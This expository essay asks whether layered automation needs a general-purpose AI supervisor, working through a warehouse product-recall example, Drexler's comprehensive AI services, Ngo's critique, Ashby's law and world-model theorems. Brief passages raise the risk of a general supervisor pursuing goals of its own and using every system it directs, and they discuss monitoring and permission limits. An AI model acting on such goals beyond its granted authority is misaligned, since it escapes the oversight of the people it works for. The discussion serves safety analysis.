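# Whether general-purpose AI is needed to supervise specialised AI in layered automation

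## What layered automation is and what "needed" can mean

In layered automation, one automated system directs or checks others that do the work. A simple example is a program that tells a hundred warehouse robots where to drive. A more recent example is a language model that plans a piece of research, sends parts of it to a search engine and a statistics package, and writes up the answer. The supervisor is whatever directs or checks the other systems, whether a model, a program or a person. The systems it supervises are usually specialised, meaning that each does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or steering a robot arm.

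Engineers have long used fixed programs and people in the supervisory role. In the last few years they have also begun to use general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, including ones they weren't specifically trained for. People disagree about whether the role requires such a system, partly because they can mean different things by "needed".

### A recall at noon

A warehouse that ships household goods might use three automated systems. A controller operates the robots that pick items off shelves. A routing program directs the robots around the floor and keeps them from blocking one another. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's orders from past sales, so that the warehouse can keep fast-selling goods near the packing stations. On most days, a fixed schedule is enough to coordinate these systems.

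At noon a supplier writes that a night light can overheat and that no more units may leave the building. None of the three systems can take that message as input. The picking controller accepts an item number and a shelf, and the item number is still valid. The routing program sends a robot to the shelf because there is an order for the item. The forecaster will record a sudden stop in sales and, unless somebody corrects the figures, will predict weak demand for night lights for weeks. The recall is an exception, a case the lower layer cannot handle, so it has to be passed up to the supervisor, a step called escalation.

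The supervisor performs five functions in the recall. One is decomposing the goal. The notice states a single aim, which the supervisor has to turn into jobs: find the shelves that hold the night light, stop further picks, pull out boxes that are already packed, move the remaining stock to a separate area, correct the sales data, and write to customers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes splitting jobs until someone can verify the outcome of each one. A job that is too subjective or too costly to verify should be split again. By this rule, "Deal with the packed boxes" needs further splitting, while "Scan every box on dock 3 and set aside any that contains this item" is small enough.

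Assigning the parts means matching each job to something that can do it. The list of blocked items goes to the picking controller, and the trips to the separate area go to the routing program. A person with a telephone handles the truck that left at eleven, since no system in the building can reach the driver. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, an assignment transfers authority as well as work, and a system that passes on a job should pass on only the permissions the job requires. For example, permission to close one aisle for an hour should not let a routing program cancel orders.

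Results then come back in different forms. The picking controller reports counts, the routing program reports positions and the packing station reports box numbers. Suppose the stock record lists 340 night lights but the counts add up to 338. Combining the results means producing one account of where all the units are, which must show the two-unit discrepancy.

Supervision also includes monitoring. A supervisor can check only the final outcome, or it can follow the intermediate steps, which takes more resources. Tomašev and colleagues consider following the steps essential for long or critical tasks. If six robots are queueing at the separate area by quarter past twelve and ordinary orders are running late, a check at two o'clock is too late to help.

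The remaining task is handling exceptions, which include the recall and the two missing units. Under the DeepMind framework, the response depends on whether the damage is reversible. If a reversible step fails, such as a trip to the wrong aisle, software may reassign it automatically. If an irreversible and critical step fails, such as loading a recalled product onto a departing truck, the work should stop or a human should step in.

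Of these functions, a conventional program can handle assigning, monitoring and combining on an ordinary day. Decomposition and exceptions are harder, because the input is a letter in plain English about an event that no one modelled. A warehouse can still write a recall procedure, and probably will once it has been through a recall, which makes the next one routine. Much of the argument over general supervisors is about how far a business can keep turning surprises into procedures before the ones it has not covered become too expensive.

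The example is invented, but its parts are not unusual. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes warehouse floors where mobile robots carry out tasks from a central coordinator, in a company with hundreds of thousands of such robots. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes supply chains in which AI agents link demand forecasting, resource allocation and transport routing.

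### Breadth, and what people confuse with it

"General-purpose" and "specialised" describe a system's breadth, which is the range of tasks it can do. Breadth is a matter of degree and is distinct from size, skill and agency.

A larger AI model can be more specialised than a smaller one. Amazon's engineers trained four models on records of robot movements, with between 13 million and 900 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All four only predict how robots on a warehouse floor will move. Developers also publish language models of around half a billion parameters, smaller than the largest of Amazon's, that can translate a sentence, summarise a letter, sort complaints by topic and write a short program. These language models are general even though they make many mistakes.

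A model's skill is separate from its size and breadth. Amazon's engineers had each model predict 60 seconds of movement on seven floors, using a week of data held out of training. The 97-million-parameter model was off by 8.7 metres on average, the smallest, with 13 million parameters, by 10.8 metres, and the 900-million-parameter model by 25 metres. The models differed in design and training data, so the comparison is rough, but size did not guarantee accuracy. Breadth does not guarantee skill either. A good routing program cannot read the recall notice, but it will plan paths for hundreds of robots faster than a language model could.

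A supervisor also does not have to match the skill of the systems below it. In a design called feudal reinforcement learning, a manager network sets goals for a worker network and learns which goals lead to reward, without mastering the worker's movements. Tomašev and colleagues see this design as a possible template for learned delegation. The manager can be quite narrow, so the ability to delegate does not show that a system is general-purpose.

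Agency means pursuing goals over time. A chess program pursues a win across dozens of moves and can do nothing else, so it has some agency and almost no breadth. A language model that answers one question and stops has breadth but almost no agency. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems made of several AI agents, describes a bare language model as a stateless generator of responses. It becomes an agent when developers add memory, planning and tools, and run it in a loop in which it observes, reasons, acts, and uses the outcome in the next round. How much agency a system has is therefore partly the developers' choice.

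Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a first-rate translation system would have to draw on knowledge of chemistry, sport, history and human motives, yet its task would end with the translated text. Such a system has very broad knowledge but little breadth by the definition above, because it does one kind of task. Similarly, a coordinator that supervises other systems might need wide knowledge of the world to understand a recall notice, without having to be able to do everything else that a general-purpose system does.

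Most general-purpose systems today are foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and can then adapt cheaply. The usual way to adapt one is fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on examples of a particular task. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) illustrates the economics with made-up figures. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, three tasks cost $3 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same three tasks cost just over $1 trillion, and each further task adds only $1 billion.

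In this picture, specialised systems remain in use because general ones cost more to run. Barnett expects developers to fine-tune a model, then compress it as far as they can while it still does its job acceptably. A specialised system may therefore be a compressed version of a general one, and may keep some abilities that its owner never uses. A model called a "foundation model" may still be narrow. Amazon uses the term for its four movement models because congestion forecasting, routing and rescheduling could all build on them, but all of those tasks concern robots on a warehouse floor.

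### How a language model directs another system

An orchestrator is a language model that plans work, hands parts of it to other systems and combines the results. A router, in the AI engineer's sense of the word, only chooses which system gets a task and does no planning. (It has nothing to do with the warehouse's routing program.) The exchange between an orchestrator and a system below it runs through text. In the warehouse it would go like this:

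1. An engineer writes a description of the routing program: its name, what it does, which inputs it accepts (a list of shelves and a destination) and what it returns. The language model receives this description together with the recall notice.
2. The model writes a request in the prescribed format, asking for robots to take the stock on shelves 14, 52 and 97 to station 6.
3. Ordinary software reads the request, checks the format and runs the routing program. The language model plays no part in this step.
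4. The result comes back as text: robots are on their way from shelves 14 and 52, but a broken-down robot is blocking shelf 97.
5. The model processes the record so far, with the new result at the end, and writes the next step. That may be another request, a question to a person or a final report.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop to ReAct, a 2023 framework that alternates written reasoning, actions and observations. Early versions were fragile because they described the tools in free prose and relied on the model to get the format right. Developers now use machine-readable descriptions with fixed types for each input, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic, lets one description work across many products. In HuggingGPT (2023), an early controller, a chat model chose specialised models from an online library based on their descriptions.

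The orchestrator relies entirely on the routing program's description and never has to represent how the program finds a path. If the description omits a weight limit at station 6, the plan will fail in a way the orchestrator could not have predicted.

*Magentic-One* (2024) shows a full version of the scheme. Its orchestrator directs four agents, which browse the web, handle files, write code and run programs. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), which builds on that system, explains that if several rounds pass without progress, the orchestrator reviews the failure and writes a new plan. In a related system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), each agent has a name and a short description, which the orchestrator uses to pick an agent for the next step.

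Such systems provide only partial evidence. Three of the four agents in Magentic-One are themselves built on language models, and only their tools make them specialists. Results from a general system supervising other general systems apply only in part to one supervising a routing program. Robotics is closer to the warehouse case. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) describes models that split an instruction into subtasks for a drone, a wheeled robot with an arm and a humanoid, although researchers typically test such coordination in simulation before trying it on physical machines.

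The supervisor can also consist of several components. In SemaClaw, a language model drafts the plan as a graph showing which jobs must wait for which, and a fixed scheduler carries it out. Zhu and colleagues chose this split partly because a nominal orchestrator often does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that other systems could execute. In the recall, a general model would break the work into jobs and a plain program would do most of the assigning, so generality might be necessary for dividing the work but not for assigning it.

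### Three readings of "needed"

On the capability reading, a general-purpose AI is needed if nothing else could do the job. That claim is false for the recall if people count as supervisors, because warehouses handled recalls with a manager, a telephone and a list long before language models existed. It is harder to dismiss when the work is too fast or too large for people to supervise, or when only machines are being compared. One working counterexample refutes it for a given kind of work.

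The competitive reading is weaker and probably more important in practice. On this reading, other supervisors could do the job, but not at a cost and quality that would keep them in business. The answer can then change with prices and differ between tasks in the same building. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation adds overhead from negotiation, checking and computation, so short, predictable, low-stakes tasks are better done directly. They add that close monitoring can make AI so expensive in high-stakes work that a human becomes the cheaper choice.

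On the safety reading, a general supervisor is needed if every other arrangement would allow too much harm. A broad system might recognise a danger that no narrow check covers. It might also be dangerous itself, if it pursues goals of its own and can use every system in the building. Average performance is weak evidence of safety, because the failures that matter may be rare.

An arrangement of specialised AIs can be adequate under one meaning of "needed" and inadequate under another. Richard Ngo bases his main objection to Drexler on this tension in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

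Four positions compete for the upper role:

- A general supervisor is necessary because, as Ngo argues, combining narrow modules for new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world.
- Narrow coordinators are enough, as in Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, where general capability comes from many bounded services working together and no single general agent is required.
- A human should hold the role, as in the robot fleets of *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), where people oversee a coordination layer that itself contains no all-encompassing agent.
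- One general system should do the work without layers, since a system broad enough to supervise every task may be able to carry out most of them itself.

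## The case that the supervisor must be general

Ngo's argument for a general supervisor concerns an overseer, by which he means a service trained to combine other services so that together they can perform arbitrary tasks. In *Comments on CAIS* he grants Drexler a large stock of modules that each do a bounded job well. He then argues that combining them for a new task would still be difficult and would take a broad understanding of the world. Ngo gives the argument in a sentence. With the missing steps filled in, it runs:

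1. A new task needs a new combination of modules.
2. To choose a combination, the supervisor has to predict its effects, including effects in domains that no single module covers.
3. Predicting effects across domains takes broad knowledge of the world.
4. So whatever chooses the combination needs broad knowledge of the world.

### The premises and the recall

The warehouse recall needed a new combination, at least the first time. Nobody had asked the picking controller to refuse an item with valid orders while the routing program emptied that item's shelves and someone corrected the forecaster's sales data. But a new task can sometimes reuse an old combination. If a pipe bursts over aisle 9 a month later, the warehouse again has to block items, empty shelves and correct the sales data, although the event has nothing to do with product safety. Premise 1 is therefore strongest where surprises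 differ in the responses they require as well as in their causes.

The recall supports the claim about prediction more firmly. Unless someone corrects the forecaster's data, the halt in picking will also send the replacement stock to shelves far from the packing stations. The picking controller does not represent forecasts and the forecaster does not represent recalls, so the supervisor has to make the connection. The supervisor can sometimes avoid prediction by trying a step, checking the result and correcting it, as orchestrators do in their request loop. That works for a robot in the wrong aisle but not for a truck that has already left, and it works badly for the forecaster's error, which might take weeks to show.

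The supplier's letter contains only a warning that the light can overheat. The supervisor has to know enough about fire to infer that staff should not stack 340 of the lights beside the aerosol cans, and enough about people to infer that customers need to read "unplug it" before they read about refunds. But a developer could train a system on thousands of old recall notices, and the system might learn all of this but learn only to handle recalls. Like Drexler's translation system, it would have wide knowledge but do only one kind of task.

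The premises, if true, show that the supervisor needs broad knowledge. They don't show that it must be a general-purpose system unless its own tasks vary too much for anyone to train a system on them in advance. Ngo assumes this much variety when he describes an overseer for arbitrary tasks.

Ngo also expects such an overseer to need superhuman planning ability and arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a system's performance. A translator's episode can end when the text is finished, which helps keep its job bounded. A system that allocates other services on a large scale has to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its episodes must last as long as the plans do. Ngo thinks a goal-directed overseer of this kind could be dangerous, but that is a separate question from whether one is needed. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer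 itself out of bounded services. In that case, he writes, the real disagreement is about how competitive the divided overseer would be.

### Tasks that do not come apart

Ngo doubts that it would compete well, because he thinks many complex tasks do not split easily into separable parts. His example is writing *Comments on CAIS* itself. Most of the time he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading. This impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed frequently as he wrote. He does not see how Drexler's model would divide the understanding of a high-level idea among several services, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

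Handing work from one service to another is difficult. Suppose one service reads Drexler's report and sends a two-page summary to a second service, which writes. Partway through, the second service needs to check whether one of Drexler's claims covers a case that the summary left out. It can query the first service, but forming the right question requires understanding much of the report, and the answer may change what the earlier paragraphs should say. After enough of these exchanges, both services hold most of the same material, and dividing the work has saved very little.

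Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might consist of modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. He expects systems built under that requirement to lose to systems that learn their own internal divisions. As evidence he cites end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, and which he thought already outperformed other approaches on the relatively simple tasks of 2019. Drexler cannot drop the requirement, because his model depends on each service doing a specific, known task. Ngo points out that without that condition, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

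Most of the recall divides cleanly. The list of shelves to empty, for example, is the same whoever reads it. But suppose the batch numbers in the letter don't match the warehouse's records, and the supplier also makes a desk lamp with apparently the same transformer. Whether to recall the desk lamp too depends on the wording of the letter, the supplier's past honesty, the number of lamps already in people's homes and the consequences of being wrong. Someone or something has to weigh these together, and the supervisor is a natural choice because every module reports to it. Today's orchestrators work roughly this way, with one model processing the whole record at each step.

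Ngo's example is one person's account of writing one essay, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are. It also supports using a single general system without layers about as well as it supports a general supervisor. If the hard part of a task has to stay in one general system, that system might as well do the easy parts too.

### Jobs with too little training data

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a further reason why a developer could not simply train a narrow system to supervise. He distinguishes two ways for an AI to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to apply to each use separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system generalises from earlier experience, so it can take on new tasks with little or no training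 for them. His example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. Without further training, it achieved the best results of its time on many other language tasks.

Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks are arbitrary. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero trained against itself and then played humans, whose styles differ from its own. One can count that as a single task or as generalisation from one task to another.

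He expects the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He is confident that it will produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and he thinks it may automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He gives the chief executive's job as an example of one that it will not reach in time. A chief executive sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing each of these well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments, and how all of that will change over decades. Developers cannot generate the training data by simulation, as they do for games, because they would have to simulate too much of the world. They cannot collect it from real chief executives either, because there are few of them and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often needs billions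 of steps even for much simpler tasks.

Ngo does not rule out that direct training could succeed with enormous effort, but he thinks transferring skills from other tasks will work well before then. Developers would train a system on tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and the system would apply the planning and learning skills it gained to running the company. He notes that human executives got their abilities in a similar way, since neither evolution nor childhood trained anyone to run a firm.

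A supervisor's job may be much closer to a dispatcher's than to a chief executive's, so a useful test of whether it requires general AI is how much data is available for its tasks. A firm with a few hundred warehouses might log a million blocked aisles a year, and its engineers can simulate as many more as they like, so a narrow coordinator could learn to handle them. The same firm might see thirty product recalls a year, each with a different letter and a different hazard, and a simulator of robot traffic would not help with those. On Ngo's argument, the supervisor must be general because of the recalls. How much of a given supervisor's work resembles recalls is an empirical question, and neither of his texts includes a measurement.

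Barnett expects developers to compress most models to save on running costs, but he makes an exception for jobs like a chief executive's. Such a job plausibly benefits from generality well beyond the human level, so compressing the model would not be worth the savings on each decision. Translation, by contrast, probably needs far less computing power.

Supervisors make fewer decisions, which makes this more plausible. A routing program that makes two million decisions a day at one cent each would cost $20,000 a day, while a supervisor that makes 200 decisions a day at a dollar each would cost $200. A firm can therefore afford an expensive general model at the top of a system long before it can afford one at the bottom. Barnett's example of the chief executive is a judgement about what is plausible, and he does not measure the benefit. His point also concerns jobs at the very top of a firm,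 which many layered systems do not include.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more formal argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, proved the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities in a set.

Suppose that 12 distinct disturbances can hit the warehouse, and that the supervisor has three responses and knows which disturbance has occurred before it chooses one. Ashby's law assumes that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each response can then produce a given outcome, such as "every safe order ships today and nothing unsafe does", for at most one disturbance, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the supervisor chooses.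 To produce the same outcome for all 12 disturbances, it would need 12 responses.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, gives a general form in logarithms:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. K is buffering, the variety that disappears without any response. With K at zero and logarithms to base 2, the example gives log 12 − log 3 = 2 bits, which is again four outcomes. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude from the law that a system should have as much internal variety as possible, since it may face an unlimited variety of disturbances. That seems to favour a general supervisor, because a model that can write any instruction in English has far more responses than a program limited to three.

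However, the number of responses a system can produce is a poor measure of its breadth. A routing program that can send each of 100 robots to any of 50 places has 50 to the power of 100 possible responses, but it cannot do other tasks, such as writing to a customer. A table with 12 rows satisfies the law for 12 disturbances, but it is not a general-purpose system. The law sets the minimum number of responses a regulator needs and does not specify how the regulator picks the right one.

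### The good regulator theorem and its successors

A later theorem, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), deals with how the regulator chooses its responses. In their setup, the regulator's response and the state of the system together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. A mapping from states to responses therefore describes it completely, and they call this mapping a model.

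To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. If A and B lead to the same outcome, one of them is redundant, and removing it makes the regulator simpler. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response in each state.

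The good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online critique, objects that a regulator that merely copies the system's state would count as a model of the system, and that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of that state. Conant and Ashby allowed that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they considered those needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different result, that an observer can interpret a successful regulator as having a model, which does not establish what is inside the regulator.

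The repaired theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* bears more directly on breadth. The regulator receives information in two batches. After the first, it must choose what to remember, keeping as little as possible. The second determines which problem it has to solve. Suppose the possible problems are so varied that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would matter for at least one of them. Then the smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given the first batch. The regulator needs this full model because it must choose what to remember before it learns which problem it will face.

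In the warehouse, the first batch is the morning's records and the second is the noon letter. The wider the range of problems a letter may raise, the richer the supervisor's model must be. A letter may concern a recall, a strike or a customs query as well as a blocked aisle, so the supervisor has to keep supplier names, staff rotas and countries of origin. If letters were only about blocked aisles, it could discard the record of which supplier made which item.

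Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a related result for agents with long plans. They consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They give an algorithm that looks only at which of two goals the agent chooses to pursue, over many such pairs. From those choices it recovers the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

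√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.32 for sequences of up to 11 subgoals and at most 0.10 for sequences of up to 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model of its surroundings, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that aims only at the next state need not contain such a model. These results fit Ngo's view that an overseer with long plans must understand what it is acting on.

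The theorem does not imply that the overseer must be general-purpose, because Richens and colleagues use "general" to mean able to reach many goals within one environment. They assume that this environment is finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed probabilities. A system that could bring about any arrangement of robots on a warehouse floor would qualify. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and proves that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that designers need a model to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

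The theorem is also weakest for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for the same agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.006, six times the probability. The agent could treat that transition as impossible and still meet the definition. Such an agent might leave out an event like a product recall.

### What reaches the supervisor

Even where these results apply, they do not determine which layer must have the variety. Of the 12 disturbances in the earlier example, the picking controller might handle five by itself, such as a dropped item or an empty shelf, and the routing program might handle four more, such as a stalled robot or a blocked aisle. Only three would then reach the supervisor, and its three responses would be enough to hold the warehouse to one outcome. A supervisor needs enough variety to match the disturbances that reach it, and good lower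 layers may handle most disturbances before they do.

Buffering reduces the requirement further. A few days of spare stock will absorb a late delivery without anyone having to respond. Principia Cybernetica Web warns that a popular version of Ashby's law, in which a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general because it leaves out buffering (K). Its example is a bacterium that can only move about more or less, yet copes with a complex environment full of food and poisons.

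An emergency stop gives a narrow supervisor a similar advantage. The response "hold every truck and call the manager" keeps everything in the building, whether the problem is a recall, a gas leak or a corrupted order file. Ashby's assumption excludes such cases, where one response gives the same tolerable outcome for many disturbances. The formal argument therefore does not show that the supervisor must be general on the capability reading of "needed".

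Defenders of a general supervisor can reply that the disturbances that reach it are disproportionately new, because engineers write procedures for events they have seen or can foresee. Three responses were enough in the example because everyone knew in advance which three disturbances would get through. If a different three get through each month, a fixed set of responses will fail. There will be no past cases to train a narrow system on, as Ngo argues about the chief executive's job, and it will be unclear beforehand which facts the supervisor will need. Conant and Ashby add that when the statistics of a system change over time, the best regulator's model has to change with them. As lower layers improve, the supervisor should receive fewer exceptions, and a larger share of them should be unfamiliar.

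The reply is right about recalls, but many escalations involve nothing new. A routing program may escalate only because it lacks permission to close an aisle, and the supervisor may grant that permission the same way every morning. A narrow supervisor can also handle new exceptions by triggering the emergency stop and calling the manager. If each stop costs the warehouse $20,000 in lost work and new exceptions occur twice a year, this costs $40,000 a year, which may well be less than the cost of running and checking a general supervisor. At two new exceptions a week, it costs about $2 million a year.

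## The case that narrow coordinators are enough

An emergency stop is a crude way for a narrow supervisor to handle something new. In Drexler's more ambitious model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), when no existing service can do a task, other services build one that can.

Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. Customers as a group do need a steady supply of new services. Drexler treats supplying them as engineering work, in which somebody defines what a service should do, then designs it, tests it, deploys it and improves it after feedback. AI can take over these steps one at a time, so that developing services becomes an AI service too.

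Drexler contrasts this with an older picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent modifies itself to gain the abilities it needs. His picture includes the same functions, but it separates the systems that develop AI from the products instead of hiding everything inside one opaque agent, so engineers can test a component by itself and reuse it elsewhere. He intends the "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean much the same as the "general" in AGI, since the services together could do whatever the agent could, and even present a single seamless interface to the user. He therefore sees no compelling practical reason to build the agent.

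The collection still needs coordinating, and Drexler has a separate argument about how much a coordinator must know.

### Managing a task and doing it

Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so a chemist and an accountant can train at the same time. Drexler thinks daily work is similarly divided, with a lot of information moving within each field and little between fields. He argues that the information and knowledge needed to manage across tasks have only limited overlap with what people use within each task.

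The manager of a chemical plant, for example, has to know that a reactor is out of service until Thursday and that the customer can wait until Friday, but she can leave the reaction itself to the chemists. If most coordination is like this, a coordinating AI can specialise in coordination.

But small overlaps can add up. Suppose the plant draws on 50 fields and the manager needs 2% of what a specialist knows in each. In total she knows about as much as one specialist, but her knowledge is spread across all 50 fields. The limited-overlap argument is good evidence that a supervisor does not have to match the depth of the systems below it. It is weaker evidence about breadth, because it is compatible with a supervisor whose knowledge is shallow but very wide, and Ngo argues that wide knowledge is needed. Drexler could answer, as he does about translation, that wide knowledge is not the same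 as breadth.

The overlap also grows when tasks interfere with one another. If a by-product of the reaction clogs a pump, the plant can change the catalyst or change the pump. The chemist and the mechanical engineer can each send the manager a price, and she only has to compare them. But if the cheapest solution is to run the reaction more slowly and renegotiate the delivery date, the specialists may not suggest it, and she will find it only if she understands a little of everyone's work.

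Drexler's evidence for the limited overlap comes mostly from human organisations, which divide labour among specialists and achieve things that no individual could. People specialise partly because they learn slowly, so the comparison may not carry over to machines. Drexler anticipates this objection and replies that even without human limits, there would be little benefit in merging the daily work of a chemist with that of an accountant. In 2019 he also found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, but language models now answer questions about both chemistry and accounting. This weakens his claim about training more than his claim about daily work, because one model can hold both kinds of knowledge without the two jobs depending on each other.

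In Drexler's heading for the argument, "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems", the broadly capable system is the whole that contains the narrower ones. The heading could easily be misread to mean that a broad system must sit at the top and direct narrow ones. A car manufacturer, for example, can design, build, finance and sell a car, while its production scheduler can only schedule production. The manufacturer is the broadly capable system, and the scheduler is one of the narrower systems inside it, even though the scheduler does much of the coordinating.

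### A gate that picks experts

The simplest coordinator in Drexler's report is part of a neural network. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component called a gate chooses which of many sub-networks, the experts, will process each input. In the standard form, the output for an input x is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. To find the weights, the gate multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, which yields a score sᵢ for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and sets every other weight to zero. For the experts it keeps,

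gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

with the sum running over those k experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two do no work on this input.

Drexler's example is a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. Its gate sent sentence fragments to a few experts out of a pool of thousands. The experts all began with the same architecture, and during training they specialised in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned them. Drexler reports that the method can increase a model's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

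The gate can be tiny compared with the experts it directs. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers and there are 2,000 experts with 8 million parameters each. The gate needs one parameter for each pairing of an input value with an expert, which makes 2 million, while the experts have 16 billion in total. The gate is then one eight-thousandth the size of the experts combined, which makes it a very narrow coordinator.

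The gate also has advantages that a warehouse supervisor lacks. It trains together with its experts, so every mistranslated sentence helps to correct its choices. Earlier layers of the network process the sentence before the gate receives it, so some of the understanding is already done. The network can also combine results by adding them, because every expert returns the same kind of output, whereas a supervisor can't usefully add a list of box numbers to a sales forecast. The example still shows that a task that looks indivisible can be divided, which counts against Ngo's doubts about splitting tasks. However, training found this division, and Ngo accepts learned divisions.

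### Matching tasks to services

For services that different teams have built separately, Drexler also suggests embedding tasks and services in the same space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent something, such as a sentence, an image or a product, and similar things get similar lists. A system could then find help with a task by looking for the service whose list is closest to the task's.

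A toy version needs only two numbers. Let the first measure how much a job involves moving stock and the second how much it involves changing records. The job of moving the recalled night lights and logging their new location might be (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

| Service | Vector | Similarity to the task |
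|---|---|---|
| Routing program | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Records editor | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Relocation service, which moves stock and logs it | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |

The relocation service is the best match. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, and Drexler imagines them encoding the kind of task, the subject, the form of the output and constraints such as speed or safety. The number of services should not be an obstacle, because he cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. He reports that the retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

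He writes that thinking of services as tiles that cover a space of tasks is useful, even if another technique proves better for finding the right tile. Broader services are larger tiles, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has developed yet.

The arithmetic in the table is trivial. Most of the difficulty is in reading the supplier's letter and working out that part of it corresponds to (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that could do this for any letter would need very broad knowledge. The nearest service may also be inadequate. If the relocation service did not exist, the routing program would have the highest score, 0.80, and it would move the night lights but leave the records wrong. Drexler expects that in a well-trained space the distance between a task and a service would predict how well the service performs, so a system could refuse matches beyond some distance. The system could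 then detect that a service was missing, but it would still have to supply one.

Matching also handles one job at a time, and the recall contains at least six. It does not put them in order, although the warehouse has to stop picks before it can count the night lights reliably. It does not detect failure either. The relocation service's score stays at 0.96 while a broken-down robot blocks shelf 97.

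If every service comes with a list of what must be true before it starts and what should be true when it finishes, narrow software can help coordinate and check the work. A planning program can put the jobs in order, and a monitor can compare each expected result with the actual one.

The hardest ability to replace is combining services in new ways. The letter as a whole resembles no existing service, and the jobs appear only after something has broken the recall into parts. Drexler's report does include a narrow system that invents combinations. To answer questions about pictures, a conventional parser takes each question apart and assembles a network of small modules for it. A question about how many red objects are left of the cube might call for modules that find the cube, look to its left, select what is red and count. The parser can assemble a combination that nobody has used before,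 knowing only the grammar of questions, so new combinations don't always take broad understanding. But this works because the designers made the modules to fit together and because the wording of a question reveals which modules it needs. The wording of the supplier's letter doesn't reveal that the recall calls for sales forecasts.

### Services that develop services

Drexler fills gaps with a second layer of services that develop other services. The first to try would be metalearning systems, which have learned how to learn new tasks from limited data. He pictures such a system as a large, slow tile that covers many tasks but needs data and computing time the first time it is used for each one. A still larger and slower layer behind it would carry out AI research, searching through architectures, training methods and data sets for ones that work. The systems in this layer would also delegate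 tasks, such as choosing an algorithm, to narrower services.

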